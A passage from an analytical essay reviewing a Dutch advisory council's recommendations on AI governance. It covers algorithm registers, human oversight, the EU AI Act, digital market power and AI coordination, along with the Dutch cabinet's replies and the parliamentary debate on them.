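The Dutch cabinet accepted this advice. It promised a register that would contain at least high-risk algorithms and eventually become compulsory for government bodies. Each body would write and maintain its own entries, stating an algorithm's purpose, its expected consequences and whether its use was proportionate. A central site would bring the entries together. The cabinet also set aside two million euros a year from 2022 to 2026 for people's digital knowledge and skills.

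The national register opened in December 2022, but government bodies were slow to fill it. In October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit reported that 70 central government organisations were using or testing 433 AI systems, and that only about 5 per cent of these were in the register. Registration was still voluntary at the time. The cabinet had promised to register only high-risk algorithms, so some gaps were to be expected. But the organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of their systems, so they often could not know which ones belonged in the register. Citizens can infer very little from an algorithm's absence from such a register.

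### Changing the surroundings

Contextualization starts from the fact that AI needs much more than an algorithm. Dutch medical researchers, for example, often have to train their algorithms on American patients' data, because Dutch hospitals use incompatible systems or make access difficult. These algorithms may work less well for Dutch patients, whose genes and habits differ.

The Council uses the term "enveloping" for changing a technology's surroundings to suit it, which is sometimes easier than improving the technology. In a playful example from the philosopher Luciano Floridi, people live in round rooms because their round robot vacuum cleaner cannot reach into corners. Most people would object to rearranging their homes for a machine, but they may have adapted to technology already, since their rooms are square partly because builders use rectangular bricks.

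On some Dutch motorways, drivers are allowed to cross a continuous white line at rush hour to use the hard shoulder, which can confuse a self-driving car that has learned what such a line normally means. Sheikh and colleagues suggested clearer markings, road signs that send signals to the car and perhaps separate lanes. They expected self-driving vehicles to start on closed sites such as industrial estates and later reach motorways, with city centres remaining far harder.

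In America, by contrast, Waymo, a sister company of Google, carried paying passengers around San Francisco in driverless cars for about two years before offering them motorway trips in November 2025. The city did not rebuild its streets. Waymo does limit its cars to areas it has mapped in detail, which is a kind of envelope, but one the company made itself. The Council's idea still holds, but its assumption that government must do much of the adapting looks weaker, at least for cars.

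The case for government leadership looks stronger for hospitals, where no single company can make everyone record data in the same way. Prins told oncologie.nu that AI will work in health care only if the data are uniform, accessible and of sufficient quality, and that government should take the lead in ensuring this.

### A national AI identity

Because no government can adapt every sector at once, the third recommendation was that the Netherlands choose a national "AI identity", meaning the fields in which it most wants to develop and use AI. These could be fields where the country is already strong, such as horticulture and logistics, or fields with a public purpose, such as health care. The government would then find out what each field needed and help through its own purchasing. Prins gave the idea a slightly different meaning in the interview, stressing that AI for health care has to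 fit the particular features of the Dutch system.

Because AI affects so much, the cabinet declined to choose between sectors and preferred to support knowledge that many of them could use, such as methods for sharing data. It regarded AI as a means, not a goal. It did call "human-centred" AI, which is transparent, explainable and does not discriminate, a core value of the Dutch AI identity. Five research labs were working on the ethical, legal and social aspects of human-centred AI.

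The cabinet had a point, close to the Council's own, that picking a few sectors in advance is risky if AI is a system technology that will reach every sector. But enveloping is largely specific to each sector, and a common format for patient records, for example, does not help greenhouse growers. The cabinet also answered a question about priorities with a statement of values. Hardly anyone in Europe would argue for opaque, discriminatory AI, so that answer does not help an official decide where to spend money first.

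### The human in the loop

The Dutch police use a program called the Crime Anticipation System to help decide where to patrol. It once sent officers to public parks to prevent car theft, because cars tend to be stolen where people gather and people gather in parks. The program did not account for the ban on cars there.

Any officer could see that mistake without training in statistics. Most wrong predictions are harder to spot, because a false warning about a shopping street looks just like a correct one. Officers also cannot ignore all advice that seems odd, because the program is useful precisely when it finds a pattern that nobody had thought of.

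Specialists speak of a human "in the loop" when a person must take each decision, and "on the loop" when a person watches and can intervene. European law gives people some protection against important decisions made by a machine alone. Sheikh and colleagues doubt that a person's presence is enough. People tend to follow a computer's suggestion even when it is wrong, which psychologists call automation bias. If the computer raises too many alarms, they stop paying attention. Over the years they may also lose the skill they need to disagree, as could happen to doctors who always get a diagnosis from software. Some systems are also too fast for people to correct. A driver needs about 20 seconds to take over from a self-driving car, which is too long to prevent an accident. Sheikh and colleagues worry most about a middle period in which machines are not yet good enough to work alone and people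 can no longer correct them but are still responsible. In the childcare benefits scandal, manual checks did not stop the discrimination.

The Council's fourth recommendation is a system of training and certificates, possibly including an "AI licence". It would apply to people who work actively with AI or are responsible for its use, just as electricians need a qualification but people who switch on a lamp do not. The training would be mostly practical, including what to do in an emergency and when to call an expert, and licence holders would have to keep their knowledge up to date. The Council left open whether the licence should be compulsory and whether developers, organisations or individual users should hold it.

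The Dutch cabinet agreed that the interaction between people and machines needed attention, but it did not commit to a licence. It pointed to the coming AI Act, which would require people who supervise high-risk systems to have suitable competence, training and authority, and it expected technical standards to define "suitable". Authority may matter more than the Council acknowledged. A certificate helps an officer who does not understand the program, but it is less useful to one who understands it well and has forty alerts to deal with, or who must justify in writing every decision to ignore one.

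### Civil society

The people who build AI systems seldom meet the people those systems affect. In 2020, when British schools could not hold final exams, an algorithm calculated pupils' grades partly from their school's earlier results. A bright pupil could therefore get a lower grade because earlier pupils at the same school had done badly. In more than 35 per cent of cases the algorithm gave a lower grade than the teacher had, and it marked down pupils at state schools far more than those at private schools. The Dutch postal company PostNL used an app that set the time for each delivery round and took little account of the weather. Workers who were too slow could expect disciplinary measures.

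Engagement means that such people take part in decisions about AI by protesting against a system, monitoring it or helping to improve it. Students at the University of Amsterdam, for example, refused to let software watch them during online exams, but two courts ruled for the university.

Digital rights groups such as Bits of Freedom already followed AI closely, but trade unions, tenants' associations and patients' groups mostly did not, although they know a great deal about the people AI may harm. The fifth recommendation is that government help them with grants, training and partnerships, and consult them early. The Council also wanted works councils, the bodies that represent a company's staff, to be more involved. Dutch employers already need a works council's consent to process employees' personal data, but works councils had paid too little attention to how AI was affecting the work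 itself.

In its reply, the cabinet listed online courses for health workers, teachers and the creative industry, and a working group in which unions and employers discuss digital change. These are useful but mostly reach people through their jobs. Under this recommendation, the cabinet announced no grants for tenants' associations or groups that represent people in poverty, the groups the Council thought least prepared.

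### Two feedback loops

The Council's sixth recommendation was that developers should receive feedback on AI systems once they have left the laboratory. It wanted one feedback loop from users, such as police officers and teachers, and another from the people affected, such as suspects and pupils. Government bodies would have to set up such feedback for their own AI systems. Where information is confidential, a few authorised people could monitor the results.

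The information needed to check whether an algorithm was right often does not exist. An employer who uses an algorithm to select applicants never finds out how well the rejected applicants would have done the job. If an algorithm advises a lower type of school for a pupil who later does well, the advice may have been wrong, or the pupil may have started to work harder. Either way, the answer comes years too late. Data can also mislead when a system influences what it measures. A bad credit rating, for example, raises a person's risk of bankruptcy and so helps to bring about the outcome it predicts.

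The Dutch cabinet endorsed the recommendation and wrote that the draft AI Act already required feedback between developers, users and citizens for high-risk systems. However, both of its examples concern developers and users. The supplier must explain the system's limits, and the user must report risks that appear in practice. For citizens, the cabinet relied on other initiatives. For example, the Sociale Verzekeringsbank, which pays state pensions and child benefit, consults panels of about 250 people when it develops and evaluates algorithms.

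Such a panel can spot a confusing letter or an unfair question. It is less likely to include the few people a system has wrongly marked as fraudsters, who may not know that an algorithm was involved. In the childcare benefits scandal, parents complained for years before anyone with the power to stop the repayment demands did so. A complaints channel is therefore not enough unless somebody has a duty to act on the complaints.

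## Regulation, international position and government organization

A duty to act on complaints usually has to come from a law, and the Council's seventh and eighth recommendations concern legislation. They start from a timing problem that the British scholar David Collingridge described in 1980. A government can easily steer a new technology but does not know what harm it will do. Once the harm is plain, people have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. The Dutch cabinet, summarising the Council's advice, noted that few people feel any urgency in the early phase, when rules are easiest to write, so companies mostly regulate themselves.

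Sheikh and colleagues find Collingridge's dilemma true but too simple, because laws, engineers, sellers and buyers all steer a technology. This continues until one design becomes normal and people stop discussing the others, a moment Sheikh and colleagues call "closure". Around 1900, electric cars competed with several kinds of combustion engine, and petrol won partly because batteries did not last long enough. A technically worse design can also win, as the VHS video recorder did on price and marketing. Before closure there are one or more tipping points, when the problems have become visible and a government can still act on them. With the internet, governments let that chance pass, and a handful of American companies shaped social media.

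Closure is much easier to date afterwards than to predict. Sheikh and colleagues write that the opportunity may last for years or be very short, and that it shrinks when a technology develops fast or many people adopt it. They add that courts, inspectorates and members of parliament are likely to notice trouble first. In 1921, for example, the Dutch supreme court had to decide whether a person could steal electricity, which nobody can pick up and carry away. It ruled that taking electricity was theft, so no new law was necessary.

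The Council wanted government to go slowly with special rules for AI, clarifying existing law where possible and keeping registers of errors. It wanted faster action on the market that AI was entering, where a few companies already held most of the data. The caution about special rules looks sensible in hindsight. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act sorted systems by their intended use, but a model like the one behind ChatGPT has no single use, so legislators had to add separate rules for general-purpose models before adopting the Act in 2024. However, they could do that fairly quickly because they already had a draft, which is an argument for starting early.

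### What the AI Act leaves out

The Council welcomed the draft Act. It liked the division into four levels of risk, with stricter rules for more dangerous uses, because the same technique can be harmless in one setting and harmful in another. It mainly objected that the Act treated AI as a product on the European market. Even if every system on sale meets the requirements, their combined use can change which jobs exist or how much electricity a country needs. The Act also left many questions to national law, such as how officials should archive algorithms and how automated decisions affect a citizen's legal position.

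Sheikh and colleagues also had more specific criticisms of the draft. It left much of the detail to private standards organisations, which know little about fundamental rights. Companies can afford to send experts to these organisations, but consumer groups often cannot. The draft also gave people harmed by a system no right to complain, although companies could challenge a government decision. Its ban on social scoring, which means rating people on their general behaviour, covered only public bodies.

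The final Act met some of these objections. People can complain to a supervisor and ask for an explanation of certain decisions, and the ban on social scoring now covers companies too. However, the duties for high-risk systems depend on standards, which were late. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 for most of these systems and August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices.

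Other parts of the Act came into effect sooner. The bans have applied since February 2025. The duties for general-purpose models, a category that the 2021 draft did not contain, have applied since August 2025. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine the companies that make these models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month.

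### The digital living environment

To cover what the Act leaves out, the Council wanted a broad legislative agenda for the "digital living environment". It modeled this agenda on Dutch government land-use plans, which have long covered homes, roads and nature together because a decision about one affects the others. Prins had made a similar comparison in her own 2018 article, which the report quotes. She wrote that digitalization, like intensive farming and the chemical industry, brings great benefits but can damage both the interests of individual citizens and companies and things that belong to everyone.

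The Council's example of such an agenda was a 234-page paper on legislation for the "electronic highway", which the Dutch justice ministry published in 1998. It set out the grounds for state action online, gave legislators a framework for judging new proposals, and examined where the digital world differs from the physical one. By comparison, the Council found that the government's current digitalization strategy was mostly a list of action points. A new agenda would also cover AI's effects on work, education, health care and energy use.

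The Dutch cabinet agreed that government should take an active part, but it did not promise such an agenda. It wrote that the general legal frameworks were broadly fit for the future, citing three studies from 2020, and that European law would soon add to them. It saw no use in deciding in broad terms beforehand how to regulate, because the right instrument depends on the case. The Council had also written that no standard approach exists, so the two hardly disagreed on instruments. But the 1998 paper was valuable because it set out the government's aims, which a cabinet can do before it knows whether it will need a law, a subsidy or a code of conduct.

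The cabinet also preferred to leave most rules to the EU. When parliament debated the cabinet's reply on 25 January 2023, Hind Dekker-Abdulaziz of the liberal party D66 asked what would happen if the Netherlands wanted to protect human rights better than the AI Act required. Micky Adriaansens, the minister of economic affairs, answered that stricter national rules would harm the country's position in the long term, and that the Netherlands should persuade other member states instead. This view is reasonable for products that companies sell across Europe, but less convincing for Dutch administrative law, because other member states will not repair it.

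### Surveillance, dependence and concentrated power

The eighth recommendation is that government should legislate on three developments in the digital market, one of which is surveillance. Companies earn money by predicting what people will do, and they can combine their data to predict it better. Spotify, for instance, can use Google Maps to see what people listen to while driving, and Google learns about their taste in music. Sheikh and colleagues thought that a ban on collecting one kind of data would make little difference, because the companies would still depend on observing people for their income.

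The Council also worried about how much the public sector depends on private suppliers. Two Dutch universities that examined Google's software for education found that Google alone decided what to do with metadata, such as records of who used a service and when. It could also change the terms without asking. The Dutch government had similar doubts about Microsoft, but switching to Google would only have replaced one dependence with another. Smaller suppliers have power too. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that software companies often decided how the AI systems of Dutch municipalities were designed. Every municipality that buys a supplier's program then applies a national rule as that supplier interprets it.

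Sheikh and colleagues warned that a government that is slow to use AI will depend on companies even more later. Starting early may reduce that dependence if the government uses the time to build up its own knowledge, but if it only buys more AI from the same few companies, it will become dependent sooner.

The remaining concern was the power of the largest technology companies, which had bought hundreds of smaller AI firms in ten years. Competition law was poorly equipped to deal with them, because it relies largely on prices to measure harm to consumers and many of their services are free. The report discusses several remedies, including breaking companies up and making them share data. Another is "middleware", software from independent companies that would sit on top of a platform and let users choose who selects their news. Sheikh and colleagues admitted that middleware would need the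 platforms' cooperation and a new way to earn money.

The Dutch cabinet said it fully agreed that the way the digital market works needed to change, and again chose to act through the EU. Under the Digital Markets Act, the largest platforms need a user's consent before they combine personal data from different services. The Data Act should make it easier to switch cloud providers. The cabinet had more direct control over what its own ministries bought. In January 2025 the Netherlands Court of Audit reported that ministries had not carried out the required risk assessment for most of their important public cloud services.

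The Council held that companies' own promises could not replace law. Unlike doctors, who share the goal of the patient's health and can lose their licence, AI developers have no common goal and no professional body that can stop them from working. Bert-Jaap Koops, Prins and other Tilburg researchers had already argued in 2006 that pure self-regulation hardly exists, because government nearly always plays some part in it.

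### Diplomacy or a race

The Council's ninth recommendation is to practise "AI diplomacy" and think less about beating other countries, although politicians often describe AI as a race. AI diplomacy means strengthening the Dutch economy by working with others, above all in the EU.

It is hard to say which country leads in AI. Sheikh and colleagues compare countries on research, data, hardware, companies and government support, and find the United States and China strong on all five. They draw on two specialists who disagreed about which was ahead. Jeffrey Ding put America well ahead because China depended on foreign chips. Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China, thought China had the advantage because it had more data and a more ambitious government. At the end of 2026 Ding's view looks more accurate, since the best Chinese models are still some months behind and chips remain a serious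 obstacle. Europe was good at research but had no technology platforms of comparable size. Foreign companies can also buy a country's successful ones, as Google did with the British AI company DeepMind in 2014.

Much of AI diplomacy is work on technical standards. A country that gets its standard adopted abroad gives its companies a head start, and China's national AI plan of 2017 mentions standards 24 times. The EU has more influence over such standards than the Netherlands alone, partly because foreign companies must follow EU rules to sell there.

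The Dutch cabinet agreed and listed what it was already doing, from talks on a Council of Europe treaty to a trade mission to the United States in September 2022, which included an AI seminar in Silicon Valley for more than a hundred Dutch companies. It also admitted that it was still looking for a way to coordinate these efforts. It listed the United States among its like-minded partners, although most of the companies it wanted to depend on less were based there. Working with the United States and depending less on its companies can both be sensible aims, but the cabinet did not say in its reply which would come first if they conflicted.

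There is a good case for national investment and competition, because a country with no strong companies or laboratories has little to offer its partners and has to accept other people's terms, as the universities found with Google. Rules cannot fill that gap, since forbidding a bad product does not supply a better one. In the 2023 debate Adriaansens said that the government was investing 230 million euros in AI knowledge, innovation and talent. Even if spent in one year, that would be little more than 1 per cent of the 20 billion euros that she said went into AI in the EU annually. Queeny Rajkowski of the conservative-liberal VVD thought that the Netherlands would never match American or Chinese spending and should concentrate on what it did well.

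Given such figures, a Dutch race against America looks hopeless, but Dutch investment can still be useful. The planned "AI factory" in Groningen, a supercomputer with a centre of expertise, combines the two approaches. The EU, the Dutch government and the region are together investing about 200 million euros in it.

### Information warfare and digital dictatorship

In its tenth recommendation, on defence, the Council warned of a growing "information war", in which states use false or misleading information against each other, and of the export of "digital dictatorship", meaning technology that lets a government watch and control its people. It wanted limits on importing and exporting such technology.

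On exports, the Dutch cabinet could point to its existing power to require a licence before a company sells surveillance software abroad, if there are clear signs that the software contributes to human rights violations. On imports, it mainly described a new law for screening foreign investments and takeovers. That law would cover the foreign takeover of a Dutch chip firm, but not a Dutch city's purchase of foreign cameras. About such purchases, the cabinet said little more than that it had a "high degree of awareness" of the risks.

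The cabinet was also reluctant to promise more official reporting on disinformation. The yearly Dutch report on cybersecurity covers disinformation only when it accompanies a cyber incident, and a separate report on threats from foreign states includes it where relevant. The cabinet did not want to dictate the content of these reports because they are written without political direction. This protects their independence but leaves open who should monitor disinformation that involves no hacking.

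The cabinet held that human judgement must remain part of every use of autonomous weapons, but it also called these weapons indispensable for defence. The Netherlands was taking part in UN talks on regulating them and planned to host a ministerial conference in 2023 on the responsible military use of AI.

### Who coordinates AI policy

In its final recommendation, the Council called for an AI coordination centre under a ministerial subcommittee, a small group of ministers who prepare cabinet decisions. AI concerns every ministry, so no single ministry has a full view of it. *iOverheid* had found a similar problem with citizens' data. Placing the centre under ministers was meant to give it political weight.

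The Council did not want a general AI authority yet. Sheikh and colleagues argued that a supervisor needs a defined field and clear principles, and that too little was known about AI's risks to establish either. Rules that suit a self-driving car make no sense for a refrigerator that orders food, so a single supervisor would need many exceptions. They also feared giving one independent body so many powers that parliament could hardly control it.

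The Dutch cabinet did nearly the reverse of what the Council had advised. The *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2022), the letter that accompanied the cabinet's reply, accepted that AI is a system technology and announced that a supervisor for algorithms would start in 2023. The cabinet did not create the coordination centre. Instead, a committee of senior officials from almost all ministries would discuss digital policy, supported by regular meetings on AI. The supervisor has a more modest role than its name implies. It is a department of the Dutch Data Protection Authority that coordinates the work of other supervisors, which keep their own fields, and this is fairly close to what the Council wanted.

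Only four members of parliament attended the debate in January 2023, according to the record of the Tweede Kamer (House of Representatives), *Verslag van een commissiedebat* (2023). Danai van Weerdenburg of the radical-right PVV called the government's reply one big evasive manoeuvre. She said it had taken almost a year and been signed by six members of the government, yet mostly relabelled existing plans. She granted that the supervisor and the algorithm register were real results. Rajkowski was far more satisfied and complimented the government on how much it was doing.

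The sharpest exchange was about the coordination centre. Adriaansens said that ministries already worked together through the officials' committee, and that about 500 companies, universities and public bodies did so in the Netherlands AI Coalition. She thought an outside centre would move responsibility away from the government. Van Weerdenburg replied that parliament could not see what happened in an officials' committee and had to trust ministers' letters about it. She wanted an independent centre open to everyone, and Dekker-Abdulaziz also asked for a centre of expertise.

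Adriaansens's objection applies more to Van Weerdenburg's independent centre than to the Council's proposal, which would have kept responsibility with a group of ministers. Van Weerdenburg's demand for openness also differed somewhat from the Council's proposal, since cabinet subcommittees also meet in private. Adriaansens conceded that the report and the government's own plans had developed side by side and that nobody may have connected them well enough. At the end, Van Weerdenburg asked for another short debate to propose motions.

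Members also doubted whether the new supervisor had enough money. It received 1 million euros for 2023, rising to 3.6 million a year later. Alexandra van Huffelen, the state secretary for digitalization, first read out ChatGPT's answer to the question, which she said sounded fantastic but had no content. She then told the Tweede Kamer that the budget was sufficient for now and promised to review the supervisor's role every year.

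Dutch policy has since become somewhat more coordinated. In July 2025 the national government, provinces, municipalities and water boards presented a joint digitalization strategy. The strategy includes AI among its priorities but deals mainly with government's own use of technology. Supervision under the AI Act is developing along the lines the Council preferred. In November 2024 the Data Protection Authority and the Dutch Authority for Digital Infrastructure advised that existing inspectorates should supervise AI in the products they already check, such as medical devices and toys. The Data Protection Authority would supervise most other high-risk uses. The Act's first bans came into force in February 2025, but the Netherlands missed the EU's August 2025 deadline for formally naming its supervisors.
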